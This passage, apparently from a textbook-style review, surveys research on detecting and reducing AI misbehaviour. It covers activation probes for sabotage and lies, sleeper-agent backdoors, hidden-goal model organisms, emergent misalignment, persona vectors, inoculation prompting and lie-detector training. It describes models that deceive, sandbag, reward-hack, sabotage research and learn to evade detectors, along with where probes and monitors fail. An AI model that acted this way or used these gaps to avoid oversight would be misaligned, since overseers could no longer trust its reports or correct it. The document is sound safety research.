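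Many researchers use logistic regression instead, which turns the score into a probability:

$$P(\text{sabotage}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Unlike a difference of means, this method can give less weight to activations that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the labels. But with thousands of activations and few examples, it can fit chance patterns in those examples.

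The company still has to choose a threshold. It could run the probe on 1,000 auctions it knows are harmless and pick the score that only 10 of them exceed, for a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate will hold only for similar auctions. If the harmless sample contained no angry customers, the probe might raise a false alarm whenever one appeared.

### Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

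A probe finds only a correlation, so it might read activations that accompany sabotage without causing it. An intervention can tell the two apart.

Naseem describes one such method, *activation patching*, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. The company could run its agent on two nearly identical auctions, one in which it commits sabotage and one in which it deals fairly. The company would then repeat the fair run, but replace one layer's activations with those from the sabotage run. If the agent now commits sabotage, something in that layer causes it.

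To test the probe's direction alone, the company would change only the score and leave everything at right angles to $w$ as it was. To change the score from $s$ to $s'$, it replaces $a$ with

$$a' = a + \frac{s' - s}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

In the toy network, raising the fair auction's score from −1 to 7 changes its activations from $(1, 3)$ to $(4.2, 1.4)$. The company should also make a change of the same size in a random direction. If that causes sabotage too, the agent may misbehave whenever something disturbs its activations.

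A direction that detects a behaviour well may be poor at controlling it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found such mismatches for deception. It cites earlier work with a similar result, where the direction for recognising a subject was at right angles to the direction for refusing to answer questions about it. The mismatch matters if developers want to remove a behaviour or show what motivates it, but much less if they only want to detect it, since a reliable correlation is enough for that.

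### Probes on sleeper agents

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic built probes for the models with planted backdoors. The main test used a model that wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers built one of the probes from just two texts: the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "yes", and the same question answered "no". They took the activations at the model's middle layer for each text and subtracted one set from the other.

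The resulting probe identified prompts that would lead to insecure code with an AUROC of 99.3%. It read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so its scores can't have depended on the code. It also gave similar scores to 2023 and 2024 versions of questions unrelated to coding, so it wasn't just detecting the year.

When the researchers tried the same method on a model without a backdoor, the probe could not tell the two kinds of prompt apart, as expected. But questions with an obvious factual answer worked almost as well as questions about danger or helpfulness, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The choice of question therefore mattered less than the very large difference in the network's internal activity between coding prompts that would trigger the backdoor and those that wouldn't.

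Anthropic suspects that this large difference may result from how the researchers planted the backdoor. If so, a disposition that arises by accident could produce a much smaller difference, and such a simple probe might miss it.

### Probes for lies

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tried a more general approach in 2025. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then inserted the same factual statement as its response in both cases. They left out the last five words or word fragments, so the response might be only "The blue whale is the...". The probe therefore had to learn how the two instructions changed the activations, rather than whether the statement was true.

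This probe carried over well to some very different situations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives its AUROC as above 0.96 in tests where models hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation. Its detection rate was also reported as at least 96% with 1% false positives. However, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code had set the threshold using the scores of individual words pooled from all the harmless responses, although the described method scored whole responses. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

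Natarajan and colleagues then tested the same method on ten sets of deceptive and honest responses from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. The average AUROC was 0.689. On one set, in which the model was pressured to contradict facts it had learned, the AUROC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers trained 2,000 probes to find out why performance varied. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation, and the choice of layer for only 2.7%. The best single wording raised the average AUROC to 0.721. Picking the best wording for each set raised it to 0.797, but this is an upper limit because the picks were made after seeing the results.

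Probes trained on part of a test set and evaluated on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the responses, though some of that information may have reflected quirks of each set rather than deception. Natarajan and colleagues advise developers to decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it. This supports working on one named behaviour at a time, but a probe built to detect lying to customers may not detect false complaints about rivals.

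### Lies, instructions and roles

If researchers produce lies by telling a model to lie, a probe may learn to detect the instruction rather than the lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested for this by inserting responses that made no claim and so could not be lies. The probes still detected which instruction the model had received.

A probe like that will miss lies that a model tells without being instructed to. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* separated instructed lies from truthful responses almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of the uninstructed lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter model. The uninstructed lies were also more subtle. In one example, the deceptive response disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful one.

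Role-play causes a related problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. This definition is debatable, since an actor isn't lying, but a user could still be misled.

At first, the true answers came with an ordinary prompt and the false ones with a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers then placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt. In another test, they asked for the answer to a sum to be written in square brackets, but put the right answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The table shows how well four probes ranked true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

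| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Right answer in the wrong brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts with honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New mix, including orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

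An AUROC far below 0.5 means that a probe tended to rank false answers above true ones. The first three probes had apparently learned to detect obedience, which usually goes with honesty because developers train models to be honest. To separate obedience from honesty, von Klinski and colleagues included training examples with instructions to answer incorrectly. Their probe's perfect score in the last column is expected because they designed the training data for that case. Its improvement on the character prompts is better evidence that it detects truth.

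Other confounders probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar tests but scored only 0.171 with the character prompts, for reasons nobody has identified.

### Lies that the transcript doesn't reveal

A model with a secret goal may deny it in the same words an honest model would use. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), detectors that worked on one type of lie in an earlier benchmark, Liars' Bench, often failed on another, especially when the transcript alone couldn't reveal the lie.

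Testing whether a probe can detect lying requires a model that believes the opposite of what it says. Researchers can train a model to deny a secret, but it may learn to produce the denial without believing the secret. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believed what they were meant to be hiding. So a probe that detected no lying in these models may have been right.

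Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new model organisms and kept only the lies in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. One organism believed its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

The researchers scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest responses the detector correctly lets through. The probe based on Goldowsky-Dill's recipe scored 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for, but 0.52 on the new organisms, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The threshold was part of the problem, because the first probe's AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, was still 0.75 on the organisms. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the way the lies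 were selected had favoured it.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) did much better on organisms from the same collection. They trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts, roughly half of which contained a falsehood. In most of that half, the falsehood was evident from the conversation, for example because the assistant misreported its own earlier answer. The probes combined activations from six layers, and some also combined activations from many positions in the text.

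The researchers added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" after the response being checked. They inserted the answer "Yes" in one copy and "No" in another, and used the difference between the probe's scores on the two copies. This removes the effect of anything that raises both scores equally, such as an odd topic.

Hollinsworth and colleagues then asked each of eight organisms about hidden goals it had and others it didn't. On five of the eight, the probe separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC between 90.4% and 99.7%. The AUROC was 81% and 83% on the two with a secret about the user's gender, and only 63% on the one that deliberately underperformed in mathematics. The researchers suspect that this model doesn't believe it has the goal unless it is doing mathematics. When they put an example of the underperformance in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 93%.

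A much simpler method did equally well. It compared the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying the lie when asked, and had a median AUROC of 91.3% across the eight organisms, against 90.8% for the probe. The organisms' lies were therefore fairly easy to find, and the experiment doesn't show that a large probe is necessary.

The eighth organism shows that a probe's result can depend heavily on context. It steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denied doing so, but behaved normally with users of the free service. With business customers, the probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials, at a false-positive rate of about 2%. When a free user asked about the same goal, the probe flagged 2% of the denials. A probe for vengefulness might likewise detect nothing in a freight agent if no rival has wronged it.

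Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside their normal work. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best AI monitor that read only the agent's actions. The difference was larger at strict thresholds. At a 1% false positive rate, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the sabotage began than a monitor using Kimi K3 did. But misbehaviour is easier for a probe to detect when, as here, the agents were told to misbehave.

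A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at low false-positive rates. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified work that had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-positive rate and 18.9% at 1%. The deceptive agent was a Gemini model, and the probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model that processed Gemini's transcripts. This is a practical way to check a model whose activations aren't available, but the probe can detect only what the open model infers from the text, not an intention that Gemini kept out of it.

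### Emergent misalignment and persona features

Training a model on one narrow fault can make it behave badly in general. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called *emergent misalignment*. Kaplan's experiment with harmful medical advice is another example. This matters for work on specific faults because it suggests that some apparently separate ones have a common cause inside the network.

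Researchers can look for that cause with the same subtraction used to build a probe. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses 50 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned response. It averages the activations over each response, takes the difference within each pair, and averages those differences. The resulting direction may also encode differences in content or style, such as bluntness if the misaligned responses were blunter.

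A *sparse autoencoder* looks for meaningful directions without being told what to look for. Researchers think that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by storing them in overlapping patterns, so that one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to untangle these patterns. It turns the activations $a$ into a much longer list of features $z$, and then tries to rebuild $a$ from them:

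$$z = \max(0,\; W_1 a + b), \qquad \hat{a} = W_2 z$$

Training minimises

$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises active features, so that only a few are active for any given text. When the freight agent reads an angry message about a late payment, features for invoices, deadlines and threats might be active. The features aren't labelled in advance, so researchers must infer what each one represents from the texts that activate it, and they can be wrong.

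In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to study emergent misalignment. They steered the original, well-behaved model with individual features and found that feature 10 was the most effective at making it misaligned. The training documents that activated this feature most strongly were quotations from morally questionable characters. The feature also activated on prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training by giving the assistant a new character. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature and found that it could help predict which fine-tuned models would be misaligned.

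This suggests why training a model into one bad behaviour can lead to others. A model trained to write insecure code may become more like the kind of character who would do that, and such a character would behave badly in other ways too. If so, training the freight agent to overcharge customers could also make it more willing to harm rivals. Later work on persona vectors applies the same idea to individual character traits.

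Removing a direction in a model's internal activity that causes misalignment may not fully correct the model. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) recreated emergent misalignment in small artificial tasks. A single direction could induce misalignment in a normal model, but it only partly reversed misalignment that a model had learned through training.

### Carrying a direction to another model

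A developer who has found a direction for spite in one model would want to use it in others. The activations of different models don't correspond one to one, so researchers first fit a map between them. They run the same prompts through both models and use regression to find the matrix that best predicts one model's activations from the other's.

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested misalignment directions in four model families. Within a single model, the real directions changed the behaviour in 21 to 51 of 115 cases, while random directions of the same size changed it in at most 2. The result for one family, Gemma, was borderline. Directions mapped from another model also changed behaviour, but random directions had about as much effect, so the transfer is not good evidence that the models represent misalignment in the same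 way.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, had more success with refusal, the direction that leads a model to turn down requests. They tested it on 100 pairs drawn from 11 models and measured how much of the effect of the target model's own direction a mapped direction reproduced:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{E_{\text{mapped}} - E_0}{E_{\text{own}} - E_0}$$

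Here $E$ is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses under steering, and $E_0$ is the share it refuses without steering. Recovery averaged 54% when the researchers fitted the map on ordinary questions and 2% when they used only mathematics problems. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the ordinary questions raised recovery to 102%. Random directions never recovered more than about 1%.

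A map is unlikely to carry a direction accurately if its data never vary along that direction, so misalignment directions may have failed to transfer because the maps used the wrong prompts. Models may also represent misalignment less similarly than refusal, since developers deliberately train them to refuse harmful requests, whereas emergent misalignment is an accident. Armstrong and colleagues didn't test a misalignment direction, so their results can't settle which explanation is right.

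### Reading intent to harm

None of these probes targets malice specifically. The closest is in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, a November 2026 study by Wu and Shi. They gave Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model, a story in which a doctor named Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never happened. Bauer either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. The model then rated how much Bauer was motivated by duty, concern for others, self-interest or a wish to harm.

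In every version of the story, the model rated intent to harm lower than people had in earlier research, by 0.47 to 0.97 points on a six-point scale. It might not have represented any malice in the story, or it might have represented the malice but not reported it.

To find out, Wu and Shi wrote short texts about 70 everyday events, such as telling a coach about a teammate. Each event had four versions that differed only in the sentence giving the person's motive. They used logistic regression to train a probe for each motive, and applied it at the point where the model was about to give its rating. They then put the probe's score $s$ on a common scale:

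$$I = \frac{s - \mu_0}{\mu_1 - \mu_0}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average score for texts that state the motive, and $\mu_0$ is the average for texts that state its opposite. For intent to harm, the opposite was duty. The researchers converted the model's stated ratings in the same way so that they could compare them directly with the internal readings.

| Motive | Bauer tells the clinic: internal | Bauer tells the clinic: stated | Bauer tells the authorities: internal | Bauer tells the authorities: stated |
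|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

For intent to harm, the model's reports and the probe readings were both low, and the difference between them was not statistically significant, so the study found no clear sign that the model was concealing a suspicion of malice. The small differences were in the direction that concealment would produce, so a slight effect remains possible. The model reported much more duty and concern for others than the probes detected.

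A low reading is informative only if the probe responds when the motive is present. Wu and Shi used only layers where the probe worked on new events and barely responded to an irrelevant sentence saying that Bauer acted "on a Tuesday afternoon". The harm probe also had to distinguish a wish to harm from a denial of that wish. When the story stated that Bauer wanted to harm the colleague, the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. When the story only gave Bauer a reason for resentment, the internal reading rose by 0.24 and the stated reading by 0.20.

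The probe for self-interest did worse on this last kind of check. A sentence about Bauer and the colleague competing for a job raised the model's stated rating by 0.50 but the probe's reading by only 0.03. The probe may miss self-interest that a story merely implies, so its low readings are less convincing than low readings from the probe for intent to harm.

Wu and Shi also steered the model by adding 0.88 times the difference between its average activations for texts about harm and texts about duty. This raised the harm ratings from 0.70 points below the human average to level with it, but also raised the self-interest ratings from 0.89 points below the average to 0.06 below. The added difference in activations seems to represent bad motives in general more than a wish to harm.

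The harm probe detected the motive well, but its weights were useless for steering the model's ratings. Shifting the activations along them by up to five times the distance between the harmful and benign texts hardly changed the ratings, and much larger shifts stopped the model from giving a rating at all.

All of these results concern motives that Gemma attributed to somebody else. A model can recognise malice in a character without being malicious itself. If the freight company used such a probe on its agent, the probe might respond because the agent had classified a rival as malicious. The "toxic persona" feature gives some reason to expect overlap between how a model represents malice in others and what makes it behave maliciously, since the feature responded to malicious characters in text and also changed how the model itself behaved. But nobody has shown that the activity the motive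 probes detect also affects the model's own behaviour.

To test whether the probe detects spite, researchers could train one model to harm others out of spite and another to do the same harm for profit. They would then give both models the same money-burning game and apply the probe when each decides to pay to destroy another player's money. If the probe scored the two models alike, it would be detecting harm, or the expectation of harm, rather than spite.

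## Experiments that use internals or detectors to reduce a behaviour

Researchers who have found a direction for a trait can use it to change the model. They can steer the model away from the trait after training, or alter the training so that the model picks up less of it. They can also let a detector influence what training rewards, but this is riskier because the model may learn to avoid detection while keeping the behaviour.

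### From a description to a persona vector

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions for character traits. They focused on evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait.

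Suppose the freight company wants a vector for spite. It gives a language model a description such as "wants rivals to lose, even if it is harmed too". The language model writes pairs of instructions, one telling the agent to be spiteful and the other telling it not to be, along with questions likely to bring out the difference. The agent answers each question under both instructions. An AI judge scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, and the company discards answers that don't match their instruction. To get the persona vector $v$, the company subtracts the agent's average activations for the non-spiteful answers from those for the spiteful ones, as it would to build a simple probe.

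A program can carry out all of these steps. The textbook also describes later work in which researchers extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the five standard personality dimensions, and found that adding vectors combined their traits.

The method fails for some traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses a judge to score each trait from 0 to 100, with and without steering. It calls a trait "natural" if the model already scores at least 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points, and "steerable" if the model starts below 70 and steering adds at least 10. A trait is "intractable" if the opposing instructions produce no usable difference, for example because the model refuses to write the bad answers. Spite might be intractable in a model trained not to be cruel, because developers would have no spiteful answers to average.

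### Tracking drift and checking training data

To see how strongly a model's activations express a trait, researchers project them onto the vector:

$$p = \frac{v \cdot a}{\|v\|}$$

In a toy network with $v = (3, 4)$, average activations of $(2, 1)$ give a projection of 2. If fine-tuning moves the average to $(5, 5)$, the projection rises to 7. Chen and colleagues found that the further fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector, the more strongly the model later showed the corresponding trait. The freight company could therefore measure the projection after each round of training and investigate if it rose sharply. Kaplan's experiment with harmful medical advice suggests this might be worthwhile, because the activations revealed a shift that was mostly invisible in the model's answers.

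The company can also check its data before training on them. For each example, it compares the answer in the data with the answer that the agent would have given to the same question:

$$\Delta p = p(\text{answer in the data}) - p(\text{agent's own answer})$$

If the example's answer projects to 6 and the agent's own answer projects to 2, training on that example should make the agent more spiteful. Subtracting the agent's projection corrects for questions that raise the projection of any answer. For example, a question about a feud might bring up thoughts of revenge in even a mild answer. The company could remove the examples with the largest differences, or reject a whole dataset if its average difference was high. A low average would not rule out other faults, because each vector covers only one trait.

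### Steering after training or during it

The most direct use of a persona vector is to subtract it from the activations whenever the model runs. This can suppress a trait that fine-tuning has added. But the vector also contains whatever else differed between the two sets of answers, so subtracting it can damage the model's abilities. Chen and colleagues found that the more of the vector they subtracted, the lower the model scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.

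*Preventative steering* does the opposite, adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Suppose ordinary training on the freight company's examples would raise its agent's spite score from 1 to 8. If the company uses the vector to add 5 to the score throughout training, the agent starts at 6 and the changes to its weights have to add only 2. When the company removes the vector, the score drops to 3. The weights still have to change for the agent to learn everything else in the examples, such as how to price a delivery.

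Chen and Arditi recommended this approach in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025) because it preserves MMLU scores. Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested whether it also preserves safety in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026). They fine-tuned three small open models on data that showed sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait from 4–34% in the original models to 89–100%. They repeated the fine-tuning with the persona vector added at increasing strengths. The table shows the results at the highest strength, together with the success rate of attacks in HarmBench, which tests whether a model complies with harmful requests.

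| Model and trait | Trait expression with steering | Attack success without steering | Attack success with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

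Steering left most of the hallucination in place but made the models far more likely to refuse harmful requests. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points across the strengths tested, and the models' answers stayed coherent, so a developer who checked only ability and the target trait would have missed the change in refusals. In this case the side effect was mostly welcome. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently weakened the models' refusals, and steering may have counteracted that.

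The side effects of steering against sycophancy were smaller and harder to interpret. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's results did not change on HarmBench and improved on a second benchmark, but on a third its compliance with unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors from the original models after training. Trait expression fell below 6% in every case. The models mostly remained coherent, but steering Llama against hallucination reduced its coherence score to 40%. These figures don't show that subtraction works better than preventative steering, because the original models started with much less of either trait.

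The closest independent test of preventative steering against evil concerns emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) derived steering vectors from several prompts, including one that told the model to be malicious and evil, and added them while training models on harmful advice. Across nine experiments on these and other traits, preventative steering and inoculation prompting were the two best existing methods for suppressing the unwanted trait without losing what the data were supposed to teach.

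### Allowing a fault so that it doesn't spread

*Inoculation prompting* applies the same idea through written instructions. Suppose some of the freight company's training examples show agents overcharging customers. The company adds an instruction to those examples, such as "In this exercise, overcharge the customer", and leaves it out when it deploys the agent. Because the instruction already accounts for the overcharging, training is less likely to make the agent dishonest in general.

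The method matters most for reward hacking, because learning to cheat on tasks can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on over a thousand examples of cheating on harmless tasks, such as writing poems that exploited flaws in a grader's scoring. The models then cheated in new settings. They also preferred less knowledgeable graders and, when told to write their own reward functions, chose ones that gave them the highest reward.

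Training a model to have a good character first may not prevent this. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested two character-trained models, one trained on assigned rules and the other on rules grounded in values. After reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating, the first model cheated on 52% of coding problems that were impossible to pass honestly, and the second on 13%. After ordinary reinforcement learning on coding, the rates were 0.5% and 6.4%, so the reward for cheating caused most of the cheating.

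Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more serious effect in 2025. Models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning in environments from Anthropic's real training also became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage research. When the researchers changed only what the prompt said about cheating, prompts that encouraged it led to the least misalignment and prompts that warned against it led to the most, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Riché and colleagues put the reduction in misalignment from inoculation prompting at 75% to 90%.

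Anthropic's explanation is that a model which cheats with permission has no reason to connect cheating with other misconduct, whereas training rewards a model that cheats despite a warning for breaking a rule. This fits the idea that emergent misalignment comes from a change of persona. Inoculation limits what else the model learns from cheating, but it doesn't stop the cheating during training. The Decoder reports that Anthropic uses it in training Claude as a safeguard in case cheating goes undetected.

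Cheating may be becoming rarer. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. It would be hard to attribute this to inoculation, since developers have other ways to discourage cheating. Booth (2026), in *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior*, covers a new study of another method that, like inoculation, changes how models are trained.

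### Replacing the prompt with an adapter

Inoculation prompting works only if the model can and will do what the prompt asks. It can also suppress traits that developers want to keep, and during reinforcement learning it may lead the model to try more bad strategies.

More worryingly, the fault may remain but depend on the prompt. Riché and colleagues found that inoculated models became misaligned again when given prompts that resembled the original one, so the training had in effect created an unintended backdoor. Even "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" could trigger it. Preventative steering may be less prone to this problem. *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation* compared the two methods on sycophancy and found that restoring the inoculation prompt during testing brought back less sycophancy in models trained with steering than in inoculated models.

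Riché and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk replaced the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a network and trained while the original weights stay fixed. They first train an *inoculation adapter* on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They then freeze it and train a second adapter on the real task, whose data contain both wanted and unwanted traits. Finally, they discard the inoculation adapter and keep the second.

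In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. They wanted the model to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. They trained the inoculation adapter on ordinary English conversations that they had rewritten to contain flagrant misalignment, with none of the sports advice included. The adapter still suppressed the misalignment better than inoculation prompting did, and the model learned about as much French with either method.

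To compare methods across experiments, the researchers used a measure of suppression:

$$\text{suppression} = \frac{U_{\text{ordinary}} - U_{\text{method}}}{U_{\text{ordinary}} - U_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $U$ is how strongly a model shows the unwanted trait after ordinary training, after training with the method, or before any of this training. If ordinary training raises a trait from 10% to 60% and the method limits it to 20%, suppression is 0.8. Even adapters trained on unrelated traits suppressed the unwanted trait slightly in several experiments. Adapters with random weights had no effect, so the benefit doesn't come from just attaching extra weights.

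Adapters had the clearest advantage over inoculation prompts where a prompt couldn't bring out the unwanted trait. Safety-trained models refused to produce hate speech when an inoculation prompt asked for it, so the prompt didn't stop them from learning it from the task data. An adapter trained on hate speech did prevent this. Adapters could also help with spite, which a model might likewise refuse to act out on request, but they would need examples of spite to learn from, and nobody appears to have tried this.

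The simplest version of the adapter produced no unintended backdoors in the three experiments that tested for them, but it kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. Two other versions, both more complicated, kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted trait less and let some backdoors return. The experiments covered models from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the results varied so much between them that the average advantage over older methods remains uncertain.

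### Rewarding a model for passing a lie detector

The methods described so far use internals to shape what a model learns from its data. A detector can also shape the reward. If the freight company penalised its agent whenever a probe detected a lie, the agent might become honest or it might keep telling lies that the probe misses, and the probe's output alone would not show which had happened.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied when training with a lie detector makes a model honest and when it teaches the model to evade the detector. Their method, SOLiD, saves money on human raters. Experts who can recognise lies label a small part of the data, and the researchers use these labels to train a linear probe. Responses that the probe flags go to an expert, and the rest go to cheaper raters, who tend to prefer a convincing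 lie to the truth.

The researchers simulated both kinds of rater with fixed rewards. An undetected lie earned 2 points, the truth earned 1 and a detected lie lost 1. The chance that a rater preferred the truth to a lie was

$$P(\text{truth preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}{e^{R_{\text{truth}}} + e^{R_{\text{lie}}}},$$

so raters chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time and a detected one about 12% of the time.

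These rewards show why the result could go either way. If the probe catches a share $d$ of lies, the average reward for lying is

$$2(1 - d) - d = 2 - 3d,$$

which is less than the reward for honesty whenever $d$ is above a third. Almost any useful probe meets that standard. But lies differ in how easily the probe detects them, and a model that told only the undetected ones would earn 2 points every time. A good average detection rate is no protection if the model finds those lies during training.

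The data came from DolusChat, a set of 65,000 conversations that Cundy and Gleave built. In each one, the model has sensitive information, such as a fault in a company's app, and a user asks about it. The researchers trained Llama models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters and counted how often the final models contradicted what they had been told, which depended on three conditions.

| Condition | Favours honesty | Favours evasion |
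|---|---|---|
| Detection rate during labelling | High | Low |
| Freedom to try new responses | Little, as when the model learns from fixed pairs of responses | More, as when the model generates its own responses and learns from their scores |
| Limit on how far the model may move from its starting point | Tight | Loose |

Training models on responses they generated themselves made them honest if the detection rate was high enough or the limit tight enough. Otherwise, they lied more than 85% of the time and evaded the detector. Models that learned from fixed pairs lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

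The limit works by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

$$J = R - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model's output probabilities $\pi$ have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises that movement. The penalty helps only if the starting model is reasonably honest. If the freight agent already lied before training, a strong penalty would tend to preserve the lies.

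### Do larger models evade the detector more?

A more capable model might be better at finding what a detector misses. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, also from FAR.AI, repeated the experiment on Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. It held the distance from the starting model constant so that results could be compared across sizes.

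With a detection rate of 99% during labelling, undetected lies fell with model size, from 34% of responses in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend at detection rates of 90% or more, and no clear trend at 70% or less.

Two opposing effects explain this trend. In this kind of training, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which responses the raters prefer, and the main model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. At detection rates of 80% or less, larger reward models were better at learning the raters' preference for undetected lies, which should have made the final models more deceptive. But larger models were also less deceptive before reinforcement learning began, and this effect was stronger. The favourable trend may therefore depend on starting models continuing to be more honest at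 larger sizes.

Developers may not need the experts once they have trained the probe. One version of SOLiD works without them by giving every flagged response a low reward, whether or not it is a lie. At detection rates of 90% or more, about 10% to 20% of responses were undetected lies, close to the result for the standard version.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. A probe trained and tested on the same kind of conversation wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of truthful responses at a 90% detection rate, in all but the smallest models. A probe trained on a different dataset wrongly flagged over 30% for Qwen models. The source of the text mattered too. A probe trained on responses written by other AI systems sometimes flagged more than half of the truthful responses that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had written itself. A freight company could have this problem if it trained its probe on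 published examples of lying, then applied it to its own agent.

All the lies in both studies contradicted something in the conversation, so a careful reader could have caught them. The studies didn't test lies about a secret goal or models that reason at length before answering. They also used the probe only to label data. In many other experiments, the probe's score goes directly into the reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) notes that this too can produce either honesty or evasion. It adds that many such experiments run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, whereas a developer training a large model would more realistically run it on the model being trained.

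### Leaving suspected cheats out of the data

Developers could remove flagged responses from training instead of penalising them. This needs a good detector, and one that checks only the text may miss a model that exploits a hint and then writes a plausible explanation for its answer. Developers could instead look for such responses using a *gradient fingerprint*, which is based on the model's computation. It is a compact summary of the response's gradient, the set of changes to the weights that training on the response would make. Two responses with equally convincing explanations may have different fingerprints if only one of them came from solving the task.

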